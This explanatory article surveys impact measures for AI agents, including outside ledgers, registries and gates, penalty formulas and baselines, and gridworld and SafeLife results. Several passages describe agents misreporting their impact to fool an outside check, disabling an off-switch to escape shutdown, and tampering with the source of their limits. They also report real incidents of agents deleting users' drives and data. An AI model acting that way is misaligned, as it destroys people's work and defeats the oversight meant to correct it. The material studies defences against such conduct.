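# Impact measures supplied from outside as limits on AI agents

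## What is an impact measure, and why would it come from outside the agent?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to an AI agent's action or plan based on how much it changes the world. Researchers proposed the first ones in the mid-2010s, hoping to keep capable AI systems from doing damage while pursuing harmless goals. An agent that has to keep its number low should do its task and leave the rest of the world roughly as it was. In the early proposals, the agent calculated the number itself. Several designs from 2025 and 2026, most of them for agents that run on language models, instead get the number from an outside source (a person, a registry, a program or a separate AI system) and use it to limit what the agent may do.

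The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores. An agent acts repeatedly on an environment. The state is the condition of that environment at a given moment, an action moves it from one state to another, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. Most of these terms also apply to language-model agents. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes such an agent by its underlying model, the tools it can call, the possible states of its environment and its policy. These agents now write and run code and manage files. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that they do so with less human oversight, which leaves more room to misread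 what a user meant.

Suppose two teams share a server whose disk is nearly full, and someone on the first team asks an agent to free space. The agent can free 40 gigabytes by clearing its own cache of temporary files, which it can rebuild at any time, or 400 gigabytes by deleting a folder that the second team needs and never backed up. If the reward is one point per gigabyte freed, clearing the cache earns 40 points and deleting the folder earns the full 400, because the reward subtracts nothing for the second team's loss.

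Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated this gap with a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in it, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but that penalty doesn't cover the other things an agent could damage, which on the server would include logs, backups and many of the configuration files. Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to expect such disruptions to be bad on average: the existing state of things partly reflects what people want, just as the folder is on the disk because somebody put it there.

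A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. Definitions differ on whether the change must be avoidable. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, told the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact the agent did not need in order to reach its objective. Breaking the vase is one, because the robot could have gone around it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, covers only undesired effects but includes unavoidable ones, such as a self-driving car splashing a pedestrian when every road to its destination has puddles. If deleting the second team's folder were the only way to free the disk space, its loss would be a side effect under the paper's definition but not under Krakovna's, and someone would have to decide whether the space was worth losing the folder.

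The people who bear the loss often had no part in the request. Economists call such a harm an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents. An agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk who misreads it places only one. The request does not have to look risky. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary, benign workplace requests in nine simulated environments and traces the harm to how the agents completed them.

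### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues suggested several remedies. One was an "impact regularizer", a term in the agent's objective that penalizes change to the environment, and the field took its name from this for a while. They also suggested giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, and learning the measure from many tasks while keeping it separate from any one of them. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture.

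The more developed design, which is slightly older, comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a manuscript dated 2015. They started from goals such as "filter spam in this account", which a powerful enough AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. They thought that listing everything such an AI must not do would be hopeless, or at least endless, so they proposed subtracting a multiple of the AI's impact from its task score. Later writers call the multiplier the penalty weight, λ. Because the task score has an upper bound and the penalty does not, a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task.

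Their baseline, the situation against which the AI's results are compared, was a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. Krakovna credits them with introducing the comparison with inaction, which much of the later work kept. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one of the best-known measures from this line of work, replacing its fixed penalty weight with one that is recalibrated as the agent runs.

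### Calculating, enforcing and acting

Any arrangement of this kind involves three jobs: calculating the impact of an action, enforcing the limit, and acting. One system can do all three, or several can share them.

In the original design, the AI measures and penalizes its own impact. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a penalty "that the AI itself calculates", using its own machinery for estimating probabilities. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a later essay, likewise concerns a measure for use "inside an advanced agent" that penalizes itself for its effects. The agent's own preferences enforce the limit. It leaves the folder alone because it calculates that doing so scores better. Armstrong and Levinstein were uneasy about this because an AI that can modify itself might change the machinery that estimates its impact. They considered the counter-argument that an AI committed to low impact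 would preserve that commitment, but did not find it fully reassuring.

Commercial developers also place limits inside the agent, though without a numerical measure. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid "data-destructive actions", according to the model's February 2026 system card (a developer's safety document for a model).

At the other end, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes separating the measure from the agent completely. A pricing service calculates a charge for each effect the agent is about to have on the outside world, equal to the loss likely to remain after every available means of recovery has been used. A ledger checks the charge against what the agent's owner has allowed. The agent only acts, and the charges come "never from the model". A registry also classifies each effect by the identity of the tool and the request it resolves to, so an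 agent under an attacker's control can propose a final bank transfer but cannot label it refundable.

Some mixed arrangements are plainly worse. If the agent declares its own impact and an outside ledger enforces the limit, an agent trying to delete the folder can describe it as a cache, and the ledger will apply the limit to the wrong number. Mohammadi rules out agent-declared charges for this reason.

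Even the baseline can be set from outside the agent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's actions as risks for an insurer to price. A contract fixes in advance the safe alternative that each action is compared with, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of running it, so the operator cannot choose a more favorable comparison after seeing the price. Only actions with outside effects cost anything, so reasoning is free.

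### The case for an outside source, and its price

An agent can be wrong about what it is doing, and any impact estimate it makes itself will then be wrong too. In November 2025 a user reported that Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with an AI agent, had set out to clear a project's cache but instead run a command that erased an entire drive. Recovery largely failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026). If the agent had estimated its impact first, it would presumably have estimated the impact of clearing a cache. A separate program that checked the command rather than the agent's intention would have found that the command targeted the root of a drive.

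Adding a second system to check an agent's work achieves little if that system also takes the actions it is judging. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to clean up temporary files left behind by other agents, and Claude began an adversarial review of its own work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the test then deleted Guillemot's data folder and a week's work. The check was carried out by another AI agent that had permission to delete files.

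An agent may also be misaligned, pursuing something other than what its operators want, which gives it a motive to understate its impact. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 classed unauthorised destructive actions as a form of misalignment, and collects users' reports of deleted files and a lost production database. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a given deletion was a mistake or something worse, but an outside measure of impact can be used without settling that question. Vaughan adds that every reported deletion happened with full access and without a sandbox (a closed-off area that confines what a program can touch) or an approval step. This is weak evidence, because it rests on the incidents people chose to report, and a sandbox restricts where an agent can act without measuring how much it changes. Still, it favours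 putting enforcement somewhere the agent does not control.

The agent also lacks some relevant knowledge. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Krakovna doubts that a useful measure can be free of human values. For example, spilling a bucket of water into a pool matters only if someone cared about that particular water. If the measure has to contain preferences, somebody must supply them, and on the server the second team knows better than the agent which folders it needs.

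An outside source can also serve many agents at once. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built a registry that rates how far people can reverse the effects of 536 tools, reasoning that permission to use a tool does not show whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. Any agent that calls those tools could use the same ratings. A separate figure can also be audited. Mohammadi's design compares charges with records of what each transaction finally cost, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no liability rule can work without a trail from decision to action. Krakovna tentatively suggests that a separate low-impact term is easier to interpret than one reward that mixes everything together.

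However, an outside source may have much less information about an action than the agent does. An agent about to delete a folder may have read its notes and checked when anyone last used it, while a registry may have only one entry for "delete". Designers usually respond with caution. Mohammadi's registry counts any action it cannot identify at the highest rate that might apply, which is safe but delays the agent when the registry lacks information. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails in simulated games of chance and found that they could be too strict or too lax. One rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Another, on a lax setting, usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. Human ratings do not reliably solve the problem either. A reviewer with AI assistance approved 148 ratings for Waghmare and Sufi's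 tools, but only 75 matched the registry.

The more serious drawback is that people have to trust the outside source. Mohammadi concedes that a charge is only as good as the person who wrote the specification and whoever audits it, and an agent that never overspends on the ledger can still cause large real losses if the ledger's prices are out of date. Moving the calculation outside the agent protects it when the agent edits itself, but the agent might be able to tamper with the outside source. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an abstract definition of the AI's probability estimates because anyone can physically modify "that box over there".

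An impact measure from outside the agent is worth having where its source makes smaller errors than the agent, or at least different ones. This seems reasonable to expect for file deletion, because a program can read the command and look up who owns the files. It is much less certain for open-ended plans whose effects depend on context that only the agent has read.

### Five ways for the figure to reach the agent

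Suppose the outside source measures impact crudely, by counting the gigabytes of other people's data that nobody can restore. The cache scores 0 and the folder scores 400.

A penalty multiplies the impact figure by λ and subtracts the result from the reward. With λ at 2, deleting the folder earns 400 − 800 = −400, so the agent chooses the cache, which earns 40. With λ at one half, deleting the folder earns 200, so the agent deletes it. This kind of penalty works through training. A trained language-model agent working on the server receives no reward, so a penalty at that stage has to reduce some other quantity that the agent or its owner cares about.

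A cap sets a level that no single action may exceed, whatever it earns. At 100, the folder is out of reach.

A budget limits the total impact of many actions or many agents. With a budget of 500 for the week, the agent could delete one such folder but not a second. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a ledger outside the agent reserves the amount for each action before it goes ahead, so that retries and helper agents can't exceed the budget.

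When an action is vetoed, the agent that proposed it receives a refusal. A gate is a component that receives each action before it runs and can pass it, block it or ask a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a separate, non-agentic "Scientist AI" judge actions and block or replace any whose estimated harm crosses a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

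A warning shows the agent the impact figure without blocking the action. The figure appears where the agent will read it, for instance in the description of the delete tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes recent arguments that information about effects belongs in the tool interface. The figure is still calculated outside the agent, but enforcement is left to the agent, which can read that the folder belongs to another team and has no backup, and still delete it.

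## How is an agent's impact calculated?

Counting the gigabytes that nobody can restore works for a disk and for little else. A general impact measure has to put broken vases, blocked roads and deleted folders on one scale, without anyone first listing all the things that could go wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such measures into two parts: the baseline, and the deviation, which is the calculated distance between the baseline and the situation the agent actually brought about. At each step the agent receives

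task reward − λ × deviation(actual state, baseline state)

where λ is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much anybody wanted it. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, while the second a robot saves by walking through a vase is worth less than the vase.

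### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the condition of the environment when the agent began work. It requires no prediction, and it works well where only the agent changes anything. On a shared server, however, colleagues save files and logs grow by themselves. Each such change moves the server further from its starting state and raises the agent's penalty, even though the agent didn't cause it, so the agent can lower its penalty by preventing such changes.

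The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. A colleague's new file would exist in that world too, so it adds nothing to the deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein used one version, a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues used another, in which the agent selects a "no-op", an action that does nothing, at every step. This baseline wrongly counts the results of the task itself as deviations. Suppose an agent must lift a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every later step until it puts the vase back on the belt.

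*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that penalty. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step, taking everything the agent has already done as given. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

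The stepwise baseline undercounts delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the measure tracks a single goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by a discount factor γ, here 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will disable the switch at the next step instead. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250.

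The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A program simulates both branches forward, with the agent idle in each, and compares the outcomes. The agent is still running in the branch where it disabled the switch, and is off in the other. Turner and colleagues compared the branches at one later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues summed the differences over all later steps. Both methods require a model that can predict the environment's future.

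Turner and colleagues also point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is in good order. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them. The inaction baseline makes sense if processes already under way will arrange things that way. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent. It probably fits the server best, since the second team will react to whatever it finds there.

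The default can be something other than doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference value that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. On the server, that would mean comparing each deletion with asking the second team first.

### The deviation

One natural distance is the difficulty of getting back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

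R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, a little less if it needs a few steps, and 0 if no route exists. The unreachability measure is then 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). With γ at 0.99, clearing a cache that takes one step to rebuild scores 0.01, and deleting the second team's folder scores 1. Unfortunately, so does deleting a hundred such folders. After one irreversible action the measure is already at its maximum, and the agent has no further reason to be careful.

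Relative reachability fixes this by looking at all the states the agent could get to, instead of only the baseline state:

(1/number of states) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The deviation is the average loss of reachability across all states, with gains counted as zero. Suppose the cache and the folder can each be present or absent, so the server has four possible states. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four. An agent that clears the cache can too, because the cache can be rebuilt, so the deviation is 0 if rebuilding time is ignored. An agent that deletes the folder can never return to the two states that contain it, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5.

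With a second folder, the server has eight states. Deleting one folder makes half of them unreachable, and deleting both makes three quarters unreachable. The measure rises with the damage, but the second deletion adds only 0.25 where the first added 0.5, and a hundredth would add almost nothing. This happens because the measure gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback.

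Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. For each goal, Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

sum over goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| ÷ sum over goals of Q(s, no-op)

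In Turner and colleagues' example, a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes it harder to produce many kinds of widgets, and one that spills paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The correct goal, which the designer failed to write down, is among those that become harder to achieve. An agent that leaves most goals about as attainable as before is likely to leave that one attainable too.

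On the server, take three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Clear the cache | Delete the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the second team's project | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the nightly software build | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Keep the web page online | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total change | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Penalty (total change ÷ 30) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.6 |

Clearing the cache slows the build slightly. Deleting the folder ends the second team's project and removes files the build depends on. Dividing by 30 turns the result into a proportion of everything the agent could have achieved by waiting, so an action that wiped out all three goals would score 1. λ therefore has to convert a proportion into gigabytes. With rewards of 40 for clearing the cache and 400 for deleting the folder, clearing the cache scores higher only if λ is above about 635.

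The absolute value bars in the formula penalize gains as much as losses. If the agent gave itself administrator rights and thereby raised the value of the build goal from 10 to 16, the penalty would be 6/30, or 0.2. Turner and colleagues penalize gains, even useful ones, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. Escaping shutdown improves the agent's prospects for almost every goal compared with being shut down, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this argument but note that penalizing every change can also get in the way of changes people want.

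The figures depend heavily on the list of goals. Had the designer listed only the web page, deleting the folder would have scored 0.

### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. Their agent kept a table of the estimated value of every action in every state and updated it over 10,000 practice runs. Each world had a hidden score that reflected what the designer really wanted, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant the unsafe behavior.

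In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, and the agent should walk to its goal without taking the dish. In the Vase world, the agent should take a vase off a belt and not put it back. In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and taking the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

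| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the three worlds, the agent did well with no penalty, and a badly chosen baseline caused the harm. The agent took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, and under the inaction baseline it rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back. The attainable-utility measure produced similar results. Unreachability scored 0 in the Box world under every baseline because pushing the box in any direction was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

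These scores show each penalty at its best, because for every combination the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score. A designer would not have access to the hidden score in practice. The researchers also used a perfect simulator to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. AUP passed all five. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and only losses counted, failed two, letting the agent disable its off-switch in one and return the vase to the belt in the other. AUP also failed the off-switch world when it counted only losses, and the vase world when it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains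 as well as losses. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support measuring impact with goals instead of states.

Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner in the Box world (called Options in the paper), although none had anything to do with boxes. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. An outside source might therefore not need to supply a complete list of goals, or even a very relevant one. However, a version of AUP that learned from experience, without a model for rollouts, failed to protect the off-switch.

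### The test in SafeLife

The SafeLife environment has billions of states, compared with dozens in gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) builds it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them, and a pattern it disturbs may keep changing long after the agent has left. In some levels the patterns also change on their own, so, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains, the agent has to learn which changes it caused.

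In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green cells that were also present. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells' final positions with the positions they would have reached if left undisturbed. This score is an impact measure with an inaction baseline, although the agents were not given it.

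AUP used a single auxiliary goal here, and no person chose it. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the goal's reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how attainable that goal was from different situations before it began training on its task with the penalty. This version of the formula divides the sum of changes by the number of goals instead of by the no-op total. In the server example, that would give 1/3 and 6.

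The two baselines were the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and a simple penalty on any cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward, against no penalty | AUP's side effects, against no penalty | Simple penalty, against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% | less reward, similar side effects |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
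| Build, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

In the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, the agent caused every change to a cell, so the simple penalty tracked the damage closely and often prevented more of it than AUP did. When new cells appeared at random (last row), the simple penalty charged the agent for those as well, and the agent wandered without finishing anything. Under AUP, the agent could push crates around with little penalty because it could push them back.

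These results call for caution, partly because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP's worst setting still did less damage than no penalty. AUP did well with one auxiliary goal but poorly with four or eight, the reverse of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also warn that the penalty shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes while learning.

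### What researchers have tried since

Later measures varied the same two parts. In 2020 Krakovna and other colleagues proposed giving the agent extra reward for how well it could still do possible future tasks, relative to the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, rewrite this as a penalty and note that it is equivalent to relative reachability when the outcome of every action is certain. They also describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent at each step for moving further from the baseline and cancels that penalty if it moves back, so the total for a run depends only on the final distance.

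A more radical change came with language models, which have no table of Q-values for anyone to read. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces each Q-value with a score from an outside overseer:

sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the baseline action|

An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that returns a number. This makes AUP a fully outside measure, because the acting agent supplies none of the scores. Each difference is now between an overseer's two ratings, instead of a gain or loss of reward on a defined goal. The penalty still uses absolute values, so an action that every overseer rates above the baseline is penalized as much as one they all rate equally far below it.

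One of its tests used text-based adventure games with ethical annotations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the available actions on one concern, such as honesty or harm. The games don't let a player do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the unrestrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54. With a target violation rate of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward fell to 49, though the drop in reward was within the variation between runs. Always taking the baseline action reduced violations to zero and the reward to 35.

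In a second test, on software repairs, the baseline was the least thorough of three candidate fixes. Always choosing it solved 12% of the problems, compared with 29% for the most thorough fix, so falling back on a safe default can mean solving fewer problems. The method's guarantee also assumes that the baseline action does no harm, and such an action is hard to find in some domains, according to the paper.

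### What the number stands for

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers a reason for an agent to care about goals nobody has given it. It models an agent and a human who share a task, in which only the human knows the true goal. The agent starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. At some unknown later time the human reveals the true goal, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. The paper calls this a delayed-specification assistance game. Until the goal is revealed, the agent has reason to stay able to pursue many of the possible goals, much as a restaurant stocks ingredients for many dishes before anyone orders.

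They prove that the value of the agent's early behavior has two components. One is the reward it expects to collect before the human speaks, averaged over the possible goals. The other is its average ability to achieve those goals from wherever it then stands. If the human has a fixed chance p of speaking at each step, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which each state is worth

(1 − p) × average reward in the state + p × average attainable value from the state

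and the agent discounts the future somewhat more than before.

Suppose the three auxiliary goals on the server are equally likely to be the true one. Their average attainable value is 29/3, or 9.67, after the agent clears the cache and 4 after it deletes the folder. Suppose also that the extra disk space brings an average reward of 0.1 per step if the agent cleared the cache and 0.3 if it deleted the folder, and that the server then stays as the agent left it. With a 1% chance of correction at each step, clearing the cache is worth 0.20 and deleting the folder is worth 0.34, so deletion is the better choice. With a 10% chance, clearing the cache is better, at 1.06 compared with 0.67. The sooner an agent expects to learn that it has the wrong goal, the more reason it has to keep its options open instead of acting on its best guess.

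On this account, an impact figure estimates how much harm an action would do if the stated goal turned out to be wrong. This reading is useful, but it does not quite justify AUP, because AUP penalizes actions that make goals easier to achieve, while the game counts them as improvements. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game. When they removed the absolute-value bars from the AUP formula, the agent behaved the same way in both of their gridworlds, so their experiments do not test this difference.

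The experiments gave mixed support. Turner and colleagues revealed a goal to the agent at the tenth step and measured its total score, using 1,000 random goals it had not trained on. In the Box world, the AUP agent outscored an ordinary agent on 78% of them. In the other world, where the side effect was bumping into a person, it outscored the ordinary agent on only 49%, with a median difference close to zero, and the researchers were unsure why.

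Another important assumption is that the human in the game always gets to speak, at a time that does not depend on the agent's actions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent which values its own options might prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it.

### What remains unresolved

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews these measures and finds open problems in every part of the formula. The first is that inaction is sometimes the most dangerous option. An agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but an expert has to define it, and the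 definition covers only driving.

It is also unclear when a baseline should encourage an agent to undo its own effects. An agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops should close it, but the agent in the conveyor belt example should not put the vase back. Existing baselines encourage either both kinds of undoing or neither. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram of the task to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from changes it made along the way, which it may reverse. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a distinct goal state.

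Many real environments are chaotic, so small disturbances grow into large differences. Almost anything an agent does will eventually produce a world very different from the baseline, so a high penalty weight stops it from acting at all and a low one permits real damage. A more accurate prediction model makes the problem worse because it predicts more of these differences. One response is to describe the world coarsely, for example by total demand instead of by individual customer. Another is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Lindner and colleagues, who trace this idea to Armstrong and Levinstein, knew of no working version. Under this approach, if next month's weather is equally uncertain whether or not the agent moves a chair, then moving the chair has no impact on the weather.

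An impact measure also has to account for which effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of something harmless, like oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not correct this, because the weight scales the penalty for all waste equally. The same penalty would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost. AUP can distinguish between effects through its choice of auxiliary goals, but then the designer has to specify what people value, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

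If a rollout simulates the agent going idle after its next action, every action that needs a follow-up looks bad. For instance, a simulated agent that jumps never prepares to land. Lindner and colleagues prefer to simulate what the agent plans to do next. An outside source would then have to know the agent's plan or trust the agent's account of it.

Another proposal is that a high impact value could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance, rather than reduce the agent's reward. This would remove the need to convert impact into units of reward, but someone would still have to decide what value counts as high.

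### What an outside source needs to run the formulas

Naiff and Goel observe that any judgment of impact needs a default world, a measure and a model that predicts what an action will do. In most of the work above, the agent or its designer had all three, but an outside source has to obtain them separately.

The model is the largest requirement. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a server with just 50 files, each either present or absent, has more than a thousand trillion states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. AUP takes less computation because it needs only one set of values for each goal, but those values still have to be learned. For file deletion, it may be enough to have a rough model of which files exist, which have backups and which programs read them.

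Auxiliary goals are easier to get from the people affected than from the agent, because those people know what they want to keep doing. Random goals worked in simulations where every state had a simple description, but it is hard to say what a random goal would be on a company's server. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more readily about what is impactful than about what is good, and suggest the cautious rule of counting an act as impactful if anyone considers it so. The score depends on the rule used to combine people's goals. If the web page is the first team's only goal and the other two goals belong to the second team, deleting the folder scores 0 on the first team's list and 18/20, or 0.9, on the second's. Taking the higher score gives 0.9, while pooling the lists gives 0.6 and partly hides the second team's loss.

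Finally, "doing nothing" needs a definition for each kind of action. For a deletion, it means leaving the file where it is. For an agent halfway through moving a database, stopping may be the worst choice available. Even an agent that only reads may change something. If it opens a single-use download link to see what it contains, for example, nobody else can open it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies reads that permanently remove an option the agent needed, and notes that recent evaluations of side effects count reads as wasted calls at most.

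## Can people label in advance which effects are unacceptable or permanent?

People can sometimes judge an action's effects without the predictive model that these formulas need. A rug's owner knows whether she minds dirt on it, and an engineer who has worked with a tool can often say whether its effects are permanent. Researchers have mostly collected judgments of what is unacceptable as feedback to robots, and judgments of what is permanent as labels on the tools that language-model agents use.

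### Learning a penalty from feedback

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that an agent already at work should learn a penalty for its side effects from feedback and keep that penalty separate from its task reward. Their fuller account, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), gives the example of a robot that must push a box across a room as fast as it can. The robot's model of the room includes everything it needs for pushing boxes but leaves out rugs, so the robot dirties a rug by pushing the box over it.

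The method starts with people judging some of the robot's actions. A statistical model generalizes from these judgments and predicts a penalty for every action in every situation. The robot then makes a new plan with two objectives in a strict order. It works out the highest task reward it can expect, V*, and considers only policies that satisfy

expected task reward ≥ V* − δ

The slack, δ, is the loss of task performance that the user will accept in return for fewer side effects. In each situation, the robot discards any action whose value falls more than (1 − γ)δ below that of the best action, where γ is the discount factor. From the remaining actions, it picks the one with the lowest expected side-effect penalty.

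With a penalty weight λ, somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay a clean rug is worth. Slack avoids that conversion because it is measured in the task's own units, here seconds. A program can also calculate the smallest slack that prevents every side effect, if the task allows it, by solving the task with and without the harmful actions and taking the difference. On the server, the two solutions free 400 and 40 gigabytes, so the slack would have to be 360. If a user will give up only 15% of the space, the slack δ is 60, and the agent must free at least 340 gigabytes, so it deletes the folder. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the task always takes priority.

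The tests used 15-by-15 grids where a robot pushed boxes over rugs or a car drove through puddles near pedestrians. An "oracle" that knew the right answers stood in for the person. Corrections, in which the person stops the robot at an unacceptable action and names a better one, needed the fewest samples. Asking about random actions also reduced side effects substantially after 500 samples, whether the oracle gave exact penalties or rejected every harmful action. Demonstrations were less reliable, and giving more of them did not always help, because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. Rejection without exact penalties did worse when some side effect was unavoidable, because the robot could not learn from it which harms were mild and which were severe.

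Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried a relative-reachability penalty, adapted to use what the robot had learned from feedback. This version did poorly, but the penalty sometimes came close to the best possible result when the robot had perfect knowledge of the side effects, so the quality of the judgments seems to have mattered at least as much as the formula.

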